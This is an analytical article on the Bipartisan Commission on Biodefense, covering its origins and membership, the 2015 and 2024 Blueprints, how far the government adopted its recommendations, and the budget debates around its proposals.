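# The influence and record of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense

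## What is the Commission, and how does it try to change policy?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a private group of former senior US officials. It studies how well the United States could withstand a harmful biological event and recommends changes to federal policy. It began in 2014 and published its two main reports in 2015 and 2024. The Commission has no legal powers. It cannot order an agency to act, compel a witness to appear or spend public money, so it depends on persuading people who can.

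Biodefense covers everything a government does to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from harmful biological events, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. It includes testing cattle for disease, running air sensors in cities, gathering intelligence on foreign weapons programs and cleaning contaminated buildings. It also includes medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests used against biological threats.

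### Why biodefense is hard to run

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), counts all 15 cabinet departments, 9 independent agencies and 1 independent institution as having a role in biodefense. The agencies range from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Postal Service, and the institution is the Smithsonian, whose collections can help investigators trace where a pathogen came from. No department can give orders to another. If government veterinarians find a new virus in livestock, the Secretary of Agriculture cannot instruct the Department of Health and Human Services to look for it in farm workers. Only the White House can direct both, usually through its National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy across departments.

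Presidents have kept changing who does that job. The first NSC staff member formally assigned to biodefense arrived in 1998, on loan from the health department, and the post disappeared after the 2000 election. A biodefense directorate opened in the White House in 2002. President Obama closed it after the 2008 election, spread its duties across the NSC, and then had to name a temporary coordinator when Ebola reached the country in 2014. Obama later set up a new NSC directorate, which President Trump eliminated and President Biden brought back in 2021.

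Congress also divides responsibility for biodefense. In its 2024 Blueprint, the Commission counted 32 committees with authority over some part of it, though its list names 33. The Commission found that most of these committees' hearings come after something has already gone wrong.

### Origins and membership

The Commission began as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. In American usage, a "blue ribbon" panel is a group of eminent people whom a government appoints to study a problem, but the panel's 2015 report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*, says that its members gave themselves the task "without a commission from Congress or the President". The first co-chairs were Joseph Lieberman, a senator from 1989 to 2013, and Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania and the first Secretary of Homeland Security. Four others joined them: Donna Shalala, who ran the health department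 under President Clinton; Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader; James Greenwood, a former congressman; and Kenneth Wainstein, who had been homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush. Two Washington research organizations, the Hudson Institute and the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, hosted the panel.

The members had worked in the system they were criticizing. Shalala lent the NSC its first biodefense official in 1998, and Ridge created the 2002 directorate. In the 2015 Blueprint, the members wrote that they shared responsibility for the system's shortcomings. Their experience gave them detailed knowledge of how agencies behave and easy access to the offices they wanted to influence. It also means that the Commission is not an outside auditor in the way the Government Accountability Office is when it examines a department for Congress.

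At least four official commissions had already warned about biological weapons or epidemics between 1999 and 2008, including the one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The new panel set out to build on their findings, and it added sustained follow-up. Its members promised in 2015 to keep monitoring what the government did, and the group is still at work more than a decade later. The Atlantic Council, which hosts the Commission as one of its own programs, calls it the only body of former high-level policymakers from both parties to have pressed its own recommendations in this way.

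Lieberman died in 2024, and Shalala now co-chairs the Commission with Ridge. On September 25, 2025, the Atlantic Council (2025), a Washington think tank on international affairs, announced that the Commission would join its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security and extend its work to other countries. The Commission then had nine commissioners, all former elected officials or political appointees. Open Philanthropy was the only donor named in the announcement. Raj Panjabi, who had led the NSC's biodefense directorate under Biden, became a commissioner in February 2026, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). He had previously been one of the Commission's ex officio members, who are scientists and former officials who lend it their expertise.

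Several commissioners wrote biodefense law before they joined. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who joined in September 2025, worked in Congress with Susan Brooks, now a fellow commissioner, to renew the main federal law on public health emergencies in 2019. She also worked with Fred Upton, another commissioner, on two laws about medical research, as the Atlantic Council noted when she joined. These careers make it harder to credit the Commission with a law, because some of its members were already working on the same problems in office.

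### From public meetings to private ones

The Commission's work usually begins in public. Before writing the 2015 Blueprint, the members held four day-long meetings with people from government, industry, universities and advocacy groups, and did their own interviews and research. The format has changed little. The Atlantic Council's *Twisted sisters*, a recording of one of the Commission's meetings, has more than five hours of discussion on the supply and storage of medical countermeasures. For *Pandora's prompt*, an Atlantic Council event on AI and biological threats, the organizers planned a panel on whether government and outside evaluators can see enough of the computing and automated research tools behind AI models.

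The Commission holds some of its meetings outside Washington. In April 2026 Upton, a Michigan alumnus, brought it to the University of Michigan. Natasha Bagdasarian, the state's chief medical executive, spoke there and described public health, animal health and national security as "very siloed", the Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy reported in *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026). Her example was H5N1 bird flu, where officials may have to rely on people to share data voluntarily, even though those people may lose money by doing so. Testimony like this gives the Commission current evidence from people who do the work. But the Commission chooses its speakers, so agreement among them doesn't show how widely the field agrees.

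The Commission then publishes reports. The 2024 Blueprint was the fourteenth, and later reports have covered toxins and AI. Its staff write recommendations in a form that a congressional office can use. A typical one names the official who should act and, if existing law prevents that, the statute Congress should amend, sometimes by section number. The Commission has also tried to reach a wider audience with a podcast and a graphic novel by the novelist Max Brooks on the history of germ warfare.

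The Commission also plans hearings at which Congress might take up its recommendations. The 2015 Blueprint suggested hearings in an appendix. A separate document, *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024), has a plan for each of the 36 recommendations, with a topic, the committees that should hold the hearing, a list of witnesses and questions for them. For the recommendation on budgeting, for instance, the Commission suggested calling the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that assembles the president's budget, and asking how departments had decided which of their programs counted as biodefense. For the hearing on how Congress should organize its own oversight, the suggested witnesses include the Commission's co-chairs.

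Congressional committees invite leaders of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense to testify. Ridge discussed the 2015 Blueprint before a Senate committee and Lieberman before a House one. In September 2025 Asha George, then the executive director, appeared at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing, which the Commission had advertised the day before. Testimony puts a recommendation on the official record, where members of Congress can cite it later.

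The Commission's private work is much harder to observe. It thanked staff at the NSC and other White House offices, along with members of Congress and their aides, in the acknowledgments of the 2024 Blueprint for considering its findings and taking up many of its recommendations. It also reported that the Obama White House had considered its proposal to put the vice president in charge of biodefense but decided to create an NSC directorate instead. If so, the Commission got a serious hearing within about a year of its first report. But this is the Commission's own account, and it is hard to check because private meetings leave little public evidence.

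### The two Blueprints

The 2015 Blueprint contains 33 recommendations, which are divided into 87 action items. Each item is a single task, and most are assigned to a named official or body. A table at the front sorts the items by deadline: within one year, one to three years, or three to five years. If the government had kept to that schedule, it would have finished them all by late 2020.

The recommendations range from protective equipment for ambulance crews to the security of stored pathogen data, but three are central. The panel concluded that American biodefense had no single leader, comprehensive strategy or unified budget, and recommendations 1, 3 and 4 call for one of each.

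The panel chose the vice president as the leader because it found a weakness in each alternative. Department heads lacked authority over one another, White House staff posts did not last, and temporary "czars" often lacked the power to enforce change. In 2007 Congress passed a law creating a White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, but President Bush never filled the position, Obama filled it without the Senate confirmation that the law required, and by 2015 it was vacant. The vice president, by contrast, has direct access to the president and can act as the president's proxy. Under the proposal, the vice president would also review every agency's biodefense budget and could direct what agencies requested. But a vice president has only as much of this authority as the president chooses to give, so the plan still depended on the president's goodwill.

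The strategy was meant to replace overlapping documents. The panel listed ten presidential directives on biodefense and related matters going back to 1969, and at least nine laws. It wanted the White House to collect them all, identify what each required and find out what the government had spent on each requirement. The vice president would then write a single plan, and the NSC would lead a review of it every four years. Trump issued the first National Biodefense Strategy in 2018.

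Budgeting was the third gap. The panel put federal spending on biodefense and related hazards at about $6 billion a year, but it could not tell whether that was too much or too little. Officials had no agreed definition of biodefense, and each office that added up the total got a different answer. The panel asked the government to collect figures from every agency each year, look for gaps and duplication across agencies, and provide multiyear funding.

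At least two of the three demands are still current. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* advised President Trump to restore White House capacity and update the national strategies.

The 2024 Blueprint is much longer, with 36 recommendations and 185 action items under six headings that run from leadership to recovery. Fifteen of the items belong to the Apollo Program for Biodefense, the Commission's technology plan, and each refers the reader to another recommendation in the same report, so the number of distinct tasks is closer to 170. The summary table no longer sets deadlines of one, three or five years, although some items have their own. Without common deadlines, the 2024 list is harder to grade than the 2015 one.

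The Commission's recommendations have also changed. It no longer wants the vice president to lead biodefense, and instead wants Congress to designate by law the National Security Advisor, who runs the NSC staff, as the leader, with a deputy for the daily work. New subjects include the risks of AI in the life sciences, the spread of disease through indoor air, outbreaks in schools, and organisms that might come back from space.

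### What "adopted" can mean

When the Commission or its supporters call a recommendation adopted, they may mean that officials *cited* it in a speech or strategy, a member of Congress *introduced* it in a bill, Congress *enacted* it (or the president did something equivalent by order), appropriators *funded* it, or an agency *carried it out*. These stages do not always come in this order, because a president can act without a new law, and a recommendation can stop at any of them. Congress creates a program in one law and provides the money in another, which it may never pass. The Public Health Emergency Fund, for example, exists in law, but the Commission pointed out in the 2024 Blueprint that Congress has not explicitly put money into it since 1993.

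One of the 2015 budget items shows that the stages can be years apart. The panel asked for a "crosscut", a yearly analysis that adds up biodefense spending across all agencies and identifies gaps and overlaps. Congress included the idea as Section 363 of the annual defense authorization act it passed in 2020, a large bill to which members often attach smaller measures. A crosscut needs staff time more than new money, so the funding stage mattered less here than it would for a vaccine stockpile. OMB delivered the first one in January 2023 and reported that 16 departments and agencies had spent about $12 billion on biodefense in fiscal year 2022.

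Congress enacted the crosscut recommendation and OMB produced the report, but OMB did not break the total down by agency or match the spending to each agency's duties under the national strategy. Without that detail, nobody can use the report to find gaps or duplicated programs, which was the crosscut's purpose. In its plan for a May 2024 hearing on the subject, the Commission wrote that the information "has yet to inform biodefense spending decisions". It has asked Congress to amend Section 363 to require the missing detail, more than eight years after it first proposed the crosscut.

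## Which recommendations were adopted, and which stalled?

The Commission has twice graded the government's progress on the 2015 Blueprint. Its *Biodefense Indicators* (2016) covered the 46 action items that the Commission had expected the government to finish within a year. The Commission questioned officials, read bills, budgets and other public documents, and marked each item as completed, partial action (the responsible official had taken some steps) or inaction. Its *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) graded all 87 items as they stood in January 2021 and added a mark, crisis action, for emergency measures against COVID-19 that might lapse when the pandemic ended.

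| Status | December 2016: 46 one-year items | March 2021: the same 46 items | March 2021: all 87 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 2 (4%) | 3 (7%) | 3 (3%) |
| Partial action | 17 (37%) | 29 (63%) | 56 (64%) |
| Inaction | 27 (59%) | 9 (20%) | 22 (25%) |
| Crisis action | not used | 5 (11%) | 6 (7%) |

The middle column shows the status of the original 46 items in the second report. A tally of 3, 54, 24 and 6 has also been reported for 2021, but the marks in the printed report add up to the figures in the last column.

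In 2016 the two completed items were full congressional funding for the National Animal Health Laboratory Network, whose laboratories test for animal diseases, and for the Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants, which go to state and local health departments. In 2021 the laboratory network was still listed as complete, but the grants had dropped to partial action. The completed list had also gained a yearly collection of data on every agency's biodefense programs and the return of contracting power to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal health department's agency for developing medical countermeasures.

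All three completed items came from the one-year list. After five years, the government had finished none of the 41 items with longer deadlines. The three were fairly easy to complete because Congress or the president could do each with a law, a budget line or an order, and none gave one department authority over another.

In April 2021 the Commission opened an online tracker to follow each recommendation in close to real time, which it announced in *New Interactive Tracker to Provide Real-Time Updates on Federal Biodefense Actions* (2021). The printed count remained in use, and a witness file for Congress dated February 2023 reprints the Commission's 2021 report with the same totals.

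### How reliable are the grades?

The Commission was grading the government on proposals the Commission had made, and it had reasons to grade both harshly and generously. Low marks support a call for urgent action, while signs of progress show donors and members of Congress that the work has some effect.

The Commission also marked progress inconsistently. In 2016 it found that White House science officials had left the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) out of their work on cleaning up after a biological attack, and it marked the item as inaction. In 2021 it found "no indication" that anyone had included FEMA in such work, yet it marked the item as partial action. In both years it found that the government had no process for writing standard infection-control guidelines for hospitals before an outbreak, but it changed that mark from inaction to partial action too. The Commission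 could point to some related steps in each case, such as a 2017 federal response plan that gave FEMA other duties in a biological emergency. Still, some of the drop in items marked as inaction between the two reports came from a looser standard for partial action.

The Commission marked funding items inconsistently. Congress gave the state and local preparedness grants $695 million for fiscal year 2021, $10 million more than authorized, but the Commission marked the item as partial. It marked the animal laboratory network as completed, although the network had received about $16.8 million in discretionary money in fiscal year 2019 and Congress had by then raised its authorized level to $30 million. The Commission also applied its crisis-action mark loosely. One of the six items with that mark asked the president to give the vice president authority over biodefense budgets, and no president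 did that during COVID-19 or at any other time.

The totals count every item equally. In 2016 the Commission said that putting the vice president in charge was the best single step the administration could take, but it counts the same as sharing analytic methods with local police. The three completed items don't include the Commission's best-known success, the National Biodefense Strategy, which the Commission marked as partial because the plan for carrying it out was so thin.

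The counts suggest that the government started work on many of the items but finished very few. They don't measure how much of a typical "partial" item it had completed, which could be a tenth or nine tenths. Finding that out requires looking at individual recommendations.

### The national strategy

Within a year of the 2015 Blueprint, two bills proposed the single national strategy it had recommended. H.R. 4909, the House version of the annual defense authorization act, directed the secretaries of defense, health, homeland security and agriculture to write a joint strategy, starting with an inventory of existing policies. In the Senate, S. 2967, the National Biodefense Strategy Act of 2016, called on the president to produce the strategy and would have created a coordination council with members from outside the federal government, another of the panel's proposals.

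In a May 2016 statement on H.R. 4909, the Obama White House objected that a comprehensive biodefense strategy was unnecessary, pointing out that the executive branch already worked under several presidential directives on biodefense. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense acknowledged that NSC staff had begun a thorough review of biodefense policy, but it could not tell what they would use the review for.

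Congress still required the four departments to develop a strategy, in the final defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. The NSC collected input from 17 departments and agencies, and the Trump administration released the National Biodefense Strategy in September 2018, along with National Security Presidential Memorandum 14, which established the structure for implementing it. This recommendation passed through more stages of adoption than most. Members of Congress introduced it, Congress enacted it, and the executive branch produced the document.

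Execution of the strategy was weak. The memorandum created a Biodefense Steering Committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who could not compel other departments to take part. The published implementation plan described the strategy's goals but did not assign responsibilities or set timelines and milestones. A yearly assessment of federal programs, due in June 2019, did not reach the White House until December 2020, late in the pandemic's first year. The administration never released a proposal, planned for late 2019, on who would be responsible for which tasks. At the end of 2020, Congress ordered the departments to rewrite the plan to include roles and goals.

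The Government Accountability Office reviewed the strategy in February 2020. By the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's account, the office found the structure promising but saw several obstacles, including that nobody had central authority over policy and budgets across the agencies. This outside review supports the Commission's diagnosis but doesn't settle who should have that authority, since either a strong NSC official or a vice president would address the complaint. Congress had also told the office to compare the government's resources with the strategy's goals, and the Commission noted that the office did not do so.

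### How much credit is due?

In 2016, while the House and Senate bills were still pending, Open Philanthropy, the Commission's largest known donor, explained why it was giving the panel a second grant. It argued that the bills contained two of the panel's three overarching recommendations, the strategy and the coordination council. It thought it reasonable to attribute the bills to the panel because their wording matched specific recommendations, but conceded that such legislation "might have been introduced in the absence of the Study Panel". Open Philanthropy's program officer judged the panel's influence partly from materials supplied by the panel's staff, who also reviewed the text before publication.

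Even so, the argument has some force, because the bills appeared within months of the Blueprint. The coordination council is a better sign of influence than the strategy, since many people might call for a strategy, but a White House council with seats for outsiders is a more specific idea. The Obama administration's objection also supports the Commission's case. If the White House thought a strategy unnecessary, it was unlikely to write one soon without pressure from Congress.

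The other explanation is that Congress was already worried. Ebola had reached the United States in 2014, Zika was spreading in 2016, and earlier official commissions had made similar complaints about scattered responsibility. Nothing in the public record separates the Blueprint's effect from that of the two outbreaks. The council is the best evidence of the panel's influence, but it did not take the form the panel wanted. The 2018 memorandum created a committee of federal officials and limited outsiders to a consultation meeting and written comments.

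The Commission probably deserves a good deal of credit for the timing and shape of the 2016 bills, and through them for the requirement in the final act. It deserves less credit for the 2018 strategy, because the NSC and the departments wrote it under a different president. The government was responsible for the poor execution that followed. The Commission had warned that a strategy without a strong leader would stall.

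### Who leads biodefense in the White House?

The panel had wanted that leader to be the vice president. According to the Commission, Joe Biden, then vice president, met the panel in December 2015 and agreed that the White House could manage biodefense better. The Commission welcomed the NSC post that President Obama created instead, but marked its recommendation as inaction. The new director could not act on the president's behalf, and other NSC staff remained responsible for parts of biodefense.

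President Trump, who had closed Obama's NSC directorate, put Vice President Pence in charge of the COVID-19 response on February 26, 2020. This finally looked like the Commission's model, but Pence's authority covered only one disease, and Trump gave him no extra power over the White House councils dealing with it. Biden had discussed the Commission's idea in 2015, but as president he also chose the NSC over his vice president.

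By 2021 the Commission had accepted that its plan "did not appeal" to presidents. It called the NSC perhaps the second-best home for the job and proposed a deputy national security advisor for biodefense, with the vice president overseeing the work. It also wrote that year that the National Security Advisor "has too much on their plate" to give biodefense sustained attention. The 2024 Blueprint's proposal to give the National Security Advisor the job by law, with a deputy, was therefore a considerable retreat. A full-time deputy answers part of the 2021 objection, provided the president fills the post and listens to the person in it.

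White House biodefense capacity grew for a while. The Biden administration issued a new strategy with an implementation plan in October 2022, and two months later Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. By the end of Biden's term, about 30 people in the White House worked on biological security, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* in August 2026. They coordinated the agencies that handle biological hazards and advised senior officials on science.

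Most of that capacity then disappeared. The second Trump administration cut the team, shut the pandemic office and closed the NSC's health security unit, and at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported that a summer of departures had left no senior official for pandemic preparedness, biosecurity or biodefense. The administration reopened the pandemic office in the spring of 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The office had two employees in 2026, down from 15 in 2024, according to *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. In July, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested records on the White House's pandemic planning and on the office's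 director.

A White House official told the Post that the administration was committed to addressing biological risks and was strengthening policies it considered too limited under Biden, but the official did not answer questions about staffing. New activity that summer included briefings with OpenAI and a reported initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office.

The history of the pandemic office casts doubt on the Commission's current proposal. Congress created that office by law, but a president still closed it and later reopened it with a tiny staff. A law naming the National Security Advisor would usefully clarify who was responsible, but it would not give that person a staff or the president's attention.

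### Congress and the intelligence agencies

The panel also asked congressional leaders to coordinate Congress's oversight of biodefense. At the start of each session, every committee with jurisdiction over part of biodefense would attend a classified briefing on the threat, add biodefense to its oversight agenda, and hold joint hearings with other committees.

Congress held many hearings, but none was the kind of joint hearing the Commission had wanted. Fifteen committees held 34 in the year after the Blueprint. The two-year Congress that began in 2017 held 17, and the next held 50, mostly about COVID-19. The Commission marked the recommendation as "crisis action" in 2021, largely because of the pandemic hearings and a new House subcommittee on the coronavirus. It also proposed a smaller remedy, a working group of committee leaders from both parties and both chambers that would draft a yearly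 biodefense bill. It had first suggested such a group in 2018, and it was still pressing Congress about oversight in 2024.

The Commission wanted the Director of National Intelligence to appoint a manager for biological threats, with control over some of the money. Such managers coordinate the spy agencies' work on a region or topic. Dan Coats, the director from 2017 to 2019, decided this was unnecessary because the manager for weapons of mass destruction already covered biological weapons. The Commission objected that this manager also ran the National Counterproliferation Center, and that most of the agencies' intelligence collection was outside the center's remit. In January 2021 President Biden ordered a review and suggested creating the position. The Commission counted all this as partial action, although the position did not exist.

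Since then the government has moved away from a single point of control. The second Trump administration broke up parts of the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats, according to former officials cited in The Jerusalem Post.

These two proposals stalled for much the same reason as the vice-presidential one. Each asked officials to give up or share authority, whether committee chairs' control over their agendas or intelligence managers' control over their subjects. A private commission can make the problems caused by divided responsibility more visible, but it has little to offer the officials who would lose authority if that division ended.

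### Hospitals

The hospital proposal followed the trauma care model, in which some hospitals take the worst injuries and others stabilize patients and transfer them. The panel wanted the health department to sort hospitals into levels by their ability to treat dangerous infections. Accreditation standards would define each level, and the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid would tie hospital funding to meeting those standards.

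The department built parts of this. It gave some hospitals money to prepare for Ebola patients, and in 2018 it announced a Regional Disaster Health Response System. Massachusetts General Hospital and Nebraska Medicine started pilot projects in 2019, and Denver Health joined in 2020. The department asked all three to help write guidelines for an eventual tiered system. In March 2020, it used emergency COVID-19 money to expand the Ebola network into a National Special Pathogen System meant to cover other dangerous diseases.

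By January 2021, hospitals were being sorted into levels, but the levels had no certification and no linked funding. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense rated the sorting and certification as partial action and the funding as inaction. This slow progress was more useful than the new intelligence arrangements, because the pilots gave hospitals new duties and gave the department something to extend.

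### BioWatch

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that the Department of Homeland Security has run in American cities since 2003 to detect a biological attack. A laboratory has to test the samples, so a warning comes hours or days after a release, when people have already breathed in the agent. In 2015 the panel told the department to replace the older detectors within five years or remove them.

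In 2016 the Commission rated this recommendation as partial action, because a Senate spending bill offered an extra $12 million for research and the department had begun testing military sensors for civilian use. In 2018 the department launched a program to find a replacement, tried out equipment at 12 sites and aimed for full deployment by 2025. But some of the technology was older government equipment that had already failed to meet the military's needs. The department also started testing before it had settled what the system must do, and before it had consulted the state and local responders who would receive the alarms. Changes in leadership then stalled the work. This was the only one-year item whose rating the Commission had lowered to inaction by 2021.

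Congress meanwhile kept paying more than $80 million a year for the old BioWatch system. The Commission estimated that the total would approach $2 billion by 2025. In its view, defenders of BioWatch had two arguments left, that visible sensors might deter an attacker and that the program strengthened ties with local health departments. The Commission thought deterrence unlikely after so much public criticism of the equipment, and argued that direct support for health departments would build those ties better. In 2021 it went further and asked Congress to stop funding BioWatch until a proven replacement existed.

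The obstacle here was partly technical, since a fast, reliable sensor for many different pathogens is hard to build, and no change in White House leadership would produce one. But the Commission had also offered an alternative that required no new technology, switching off the old detectors, and Congress did not adopt it within the five years the panel had allowed. The department's own capacity has since shrunk. The Jerusalem Post reported that the reorganization that broke up the intelligence units also split parts of Homeland Security responsible for biological threats.

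## Were the proposals too costly, or was Congress slow to pay?

In its 2015 Blueprint, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense mostly asked officials to reorganize work they were already doing. In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), it also proposed developing 15 technologies, at a cost of up to about $10 billion a year. It wrote that these technologies, together with the 2015 reforms, would "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030".

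Four of the technologies concern vaccines and drugs. Researchers would develop a vaccine against at least one virus in each of the 25 viral families known to infect humans, so that they could adapt it when a related virus appeared. They would also run early safety trials of drugs that work against many viruses before an outbreak, design manufacturing that can switch quickly between products, and find ways to give vaccines without needles. Four more technologies would detect infections: cheap handheld genetic sequencers, sensors that detect illness before symptoms appear, tests that can each check for almost every known pathogen, and rapid home tests. Three deal with information: software that scans online sources for signs of an outbreak, a national public health data system, and a forecasting center. The other four are better protective equipment, buildings in which disease spreads less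 easily, safer laboratories, and tools for tracing an engineered pathogen to its maker. The Commission added AI to the list in July 2026.

Some of these technologies already existed in 2021 and needed wider use, while others were only prototypes. The Commission did not rank them or price them individually. In *The Athena Agenda* (2022), a follow-up report, it priced the whole program at $100 billion over ten years and still hoped to finish by 2030. The 2024 Blueprint refers instead to eliminating pandemics within ten years, which moves the date to about 2034.

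### What would the program be worth?

The Commission justified the price by pointing to COVID-19, which it expected to cost the United States more than $16 trillion. That figure comes from the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, whose estimate includes a dollar value for deaths and illness as well as lost output. A $100 billion program would cost less than 1% of that. But the comparison only justifies the spending if another pandemic of that size is coming and the program would stop it.

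A rough calculation shows how much depends on those assumptions. Nita Madhav and colleagues estimated a roughly 50% chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within 25 years, according to *Biosecurity 2026*, a bibliography by Graham, Keay and colleagues (2026) for a conference at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. If the risk is the same every year, the chance in a given decade is about 24%, and the expected loss is about $3.9 trillion. A $100 billion program that protected the country for a decade would pay for itself if it cut that loss by 2.6%.

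Suppose the program has a one-in-ten chance of working and success would halve the damage. The expected saving is then about $190 billion, nearly twice the cost. If success would cut the damage by only a tenth, the expected saving falls to about $39 billion, less than the program would cost. The return would also be lower if the program needed upkeep, ran late, or produced inventions that would have been made without it. It would be higher if the protection lasted longer than a decade.

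The investment therefore looks worthwhile on fairly modest assumptions, even if it doesn't end pandemics. But the Commission did not make this case. Its staff interviewed 66 experts and held four roundtables but used no quantitative methods in their analysis, so members of Congress could not learn from the report what chance of success $10 billion a year would buy.

### What Congress paid for

In September 2021 the Biden White House published its own pandemic preparedness plan, which would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. The plan addressed many of the same needs as the commission's proposals, including vaccines, tests and protective equipment, and also cited the Apollo program as a model.

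The similarity doesn't show that the White House drew on the Commission, because both borrowed ideas that scientists were already promoting. The vaccine researchers Barney Graham and Kizzmekia Corbett, for example, had argued for prototype vaccines in a 2020 article that the Commission cited. Some influence is plausible, since Jason Matheny, whom the Commission thanked for his advice on the Apollo report, joined the Biden White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. But it is safer to say that the plan resembled the Commission's work. In 2022 the Commission began asking for the Apollo Program "or its equivalent", which could include a plan written by someone else.

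Biden's budget for fiscal year 2023 requested $88.2 billion over five years for his plan, and his next budget requested $20 billion. Congress approved neither request.

President Trump's 2026 budget then proposed cutting about $3.4 billion from the $30.3 billion in existing biodefense funding, according to *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs 2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. OMB's figure for 2022 was only $12 billion, so the two evidently counted different things. Jeremy Faust (2026), a physician, wrote in his newsletter *Inside Medicine* that Congress had rejected the administration's plan to shrink and reorganize the health department, and that by October 2026 it looked certain to do so again.

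ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* lists the amounts for some of the main programs. ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the health department that includes BARDA.

| Program | 2025 final | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA (development of countermeasures) | $1,015m | $1,050m | $654m |
| Project BioShield (purchase of countermeasures) | $825m | $850m | $725m |
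| Strategic National Stockpile | $980m | $1,000m | $938m |
| Hospital Preparedness Program agreements | $240m | $240m | $0 |
| Regional Disaster Health Response System | $7m | $7m | $0 |

About $105 million of the proposed BARDA cut comes from moving staff costs to another budget line. The request would also end the Regional Disaster Health Response System, whose pilot projects had carried out part of the Commission's hospital proposal.

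Congress had not settled the 2027 amounts by mid-November. The House committee approved its health bill in June on a party-line vote (Association for Clinical and Translational Science, *News from the Hill*, 2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 16. Congress has protected the existing programs and given some small increases, but it has not added anything close to $10 billion a year.

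Federal health agencies have since arrived at a similar figure, so the Commission's price was not unusual. In July 2026 they estimated that they needed $53.5 billion for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, $33.5 billion more than flat funding would provide, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The gap is about $11 billion a year, although the estimate also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The agencies were also asking for money for themselves, and ASPR (2026) acknowledged that they had calculated the need "without regard to competing priorities".

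### Why is the money slow?

The proposals' cost explains part of the delay. An extra $10 billion a year would raise federal biodefense spending by a third on CSIS's count and by more than four-fifths on OMB's. Yet Congress finds such sums in emergencies, appropriating $7.7 billion for H1N1 influenza in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014, as the Commission noted in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018). Emergency money also arrives late. Congress took seven months to approve $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016, and meanwhile officials took money from existing biodefense programs.

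The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, has called this pattern a "react and forget" cycle. Project BioShield is a good example. In 2004, less than three years after the anthrax letters, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of countermeasure purchases. Companies could count on a buyer, and the fund helped add 14 products to the national stockpile. When the money ran out, Congress went back to deciding the amount each year. The Commission asked Congress to restore the long-term fund and to put at least $2 billion into the Public Health Emergency Fund, which then held about $57,000.

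The Commission also blamed the budget process. OMB negotiates with each department separately, and then 12 appropriations subcommittees in each chamber of Congress fund the programs in their own areas. Past spending often determines the next year's amount more than the threat does. In 2018 the Commission recommended that OMB send Congress a single biodefense request, combining the crosscut with evidence of what programs achieved, how they served the national strategy and what they would need over five years. This proposal had a precedent in a 1984 law that requires OMB to treat agencies' requests for Arctic research as one. The congressional working group that the Commission first proposed in 2018 would also find ways for the subcommittees to coordinate.

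A unified budget was also the Commission's best reply to complaints about cost, because it could show which weak programs to cut. But Al Mauroni, a longtime analyst of policy on weapons of mass destruction, doubts that Congress wants one. In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, a critique of the CSIS report, he wrote that members "like having separate buckets of money for distinct constituent groups". Congress never required the detail missing from the crosscut, which supports his view. He also thinks Congress keeps BioWatch because members fear blame if they cancel it and an attack follows. If so, a proposal can stall even when it would save money.

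The length of the Commission's list has probably made the problem worse, because Congress can fund a few cheap tasks from the 185 action items and 15 unranked technologies and put off the rest. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar complaint about the agencies' 2026 estimate, telling CIDRAP that divided responsibility keeps the government from setting clear priorities. The Atlantic Council partly addressed the lack of priorities in September 2026 by separating a few immediate steps from the rest of the 2024 Blueprint.

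The crisis cycle fits the record best of these explanations because it accounts for both the large emergency sums and the neglect between emergencies. Price explains more about the Apollo Program than about the 2015 reforms, many of which stalled even though they cost little.

### A shorter list

The CSIS working group set out to write a list of proposals that Congress could act on quickly. CSIS published it as *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, with support from the Gates Foundation. The lead author, Paul Friedrichs, was the first director of the White House pandemic office. The summary has 22 recommendations, which the group called "eminently affordable", partly because the government could pay for them by dropping inefficient programs.

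Several of the group's recommendations match the Commission's own, including a White House office with authority over biodefense budgets and an end to BioWatch. The list is easier to use than the 2024 Blueprint, but it isn't clearly cheaper. One recommendation combines five actions, including restored research funding, new factories for emergency production and the ability to deliver countermeasures within 100 days. The group gave no total cost, and Mauroni read much of the list as a request for more money across the board.

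Friedrichs also wrote that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, and that none has been fully funded or carried out. Most of those plans did not come from the Commission, so the cost and number of its proposals cannot explain why most of them fell short. CSIS's shorter list may also fall short, because it depends on the same Congress.

### Would the 2015 Blueprint have reduced the harm of COVID-19?

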